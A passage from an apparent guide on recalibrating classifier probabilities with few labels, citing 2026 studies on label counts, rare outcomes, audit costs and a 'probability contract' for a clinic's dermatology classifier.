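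The guide gives the wrong title for the paper it cites, and the paper is mostly theory about a different problem. In *Recalibrating Many Questions with Few Labels*, Li and Yang (2026) ask how much a developer can learn when one model answers many yes-or-no questions and each question has only a few labels. They make three practical recommendations, none of which is that 50 labels are enough.

They do show how to use few labels well. With 300 questions and 16 labels each, they recommend fitting one recalibration curve to all 4,800 labels and then correcting each question separately. Ignoring constant factors, they estimate a squared error of about 0.0035 for the shared curve, compared with 0.16 for a curve fitted to one question's 16 labels. The separate correction should be able to shrink to zero, because differences smaller than about 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of labels per question,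 aren't worth correcting.

In simulations, choosing a correction method separately for each question gave up to 14.6 times the error of the best fixed method, while choosing one method for all questions never gave more than 1.4 times the best fixed method's error. A clinic could likewise choose one method for all its patient groups, though the theory assumes that reported probabilities have the same distribution for every question, which may not hold for patient groups.

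*MedJev* (2026) tested recalibration with small numbers of labels. A general decision model predicted deaths in hospital without any training on that task. Refitting its intercept and slope with 50 labels cut the ECE from 0.286 to about 0.03. With 200 labels, the ECE ranged from 0.014 to 0.064 across several medical tasks.

Öhman and Koufakou (2026), in *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, found that the answer depends on the data. They trained classifiers to recognise five emotions in one collection of texts and applied them to another. The classifiers could disagree enormously about how common an emotion was: on the same texts, one found fear in 71% and another in 8%, although they ranked the texts similarly. The researchers then recalibrated with 25, 50 or 100 labels from the new collection:

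- On film subtitles, about 50 labels worked almost as well as the full set.
- On Reddit comments, some emotions were so rare that small random samples often contained no examples, and recalibration was impossible. When the sample was sure to include both kinds of text, 25 labels were almost enough.
- On a collection of social media posts, more labels hardly helped, because recalibration couldn't repair most of the remaining error.

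For rare outcomes, the number of events matters more than the number of labels. If 2% of patients have a condition, a random sample of 50 will contain no cases 36% of the time, and the clinic would need about 1,000 patients to find 20 cases. It could search for extra cases, but it would have to weight them to match their real frequency to avoid inflating the predicted risks, as the resampling did in the Kawasaki study.

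Fifty labels can therefore remove most of a large error when the outcome is common and the model still ranks cases well. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) similarly found little gain from calibration beyond about 100 labels in its text-classification tasks. But the clinic uses these labels only to fit the correction and needs others to test it. For a risk model, that test still requires the usual minimum of 100 to 200 cases with the rarer outcome.

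### Cost, scarce data and unforeseen shifts

Much of this labelling is free for the clinic at first, which matters because developers may object that it is too expensive. The dermatologist sees every patient anyway before the clinic adopts the classifier, so the clinic can run the classifier in the background and compare its answers with the dermatologist's diagnoses.

Audits do require some extra referrals later. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the calibrated classifier avoids 480 referrals compared with referring everyone. Auditing one in 20 of the 800 patients the nurse would treat adds at most 40. Those 40 cases would probably reveal a fall in accuracy from 95% to 80%, but not one from 95% to 92%. The objection is stronger where getting a label requires surgery or years of waiting, and a developer may then have to accept wide intervals and slow checks.

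Data from new settings is often scarce. If the clinic has only 40 local answers at 0.95 and 36 are right, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from about 77% to 96%. The clinic can't tell whether the classifier meets its threshold, so it should keep referring patients while it collects more diagnoses. Testing on deliberately damaged photographs can help find weaknesses in the meantime. These photographs don't replace local cases, and a developer who chooses a method for its results on them may get worse calibration on ordinary photographs.

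No evaluator can test for every shift, but the clinic can limit what it claims about its classifier. Roitman describes a "probability contract", which states the calibration metric and its limit, the population it applies to, how often someone will check calibration, and what happens if the model fails. The clinic should base the limit on the decision the classifier informs rather than pick a round figure such as an ECE of 0.05.

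The clinic's contract could cover one version of the classifier, used for six months on close-ups from the clinic's own camera. A change of camera or version would end the contract early, and the nurse would refer every patient until the clinic had retested the classifier. She would still make some wrong decisions after an unforeseen shift. The number would depend largely on how soon the random audits revealed the shift, so a clinic that treats more dangerous conditions should audit more of its patients.
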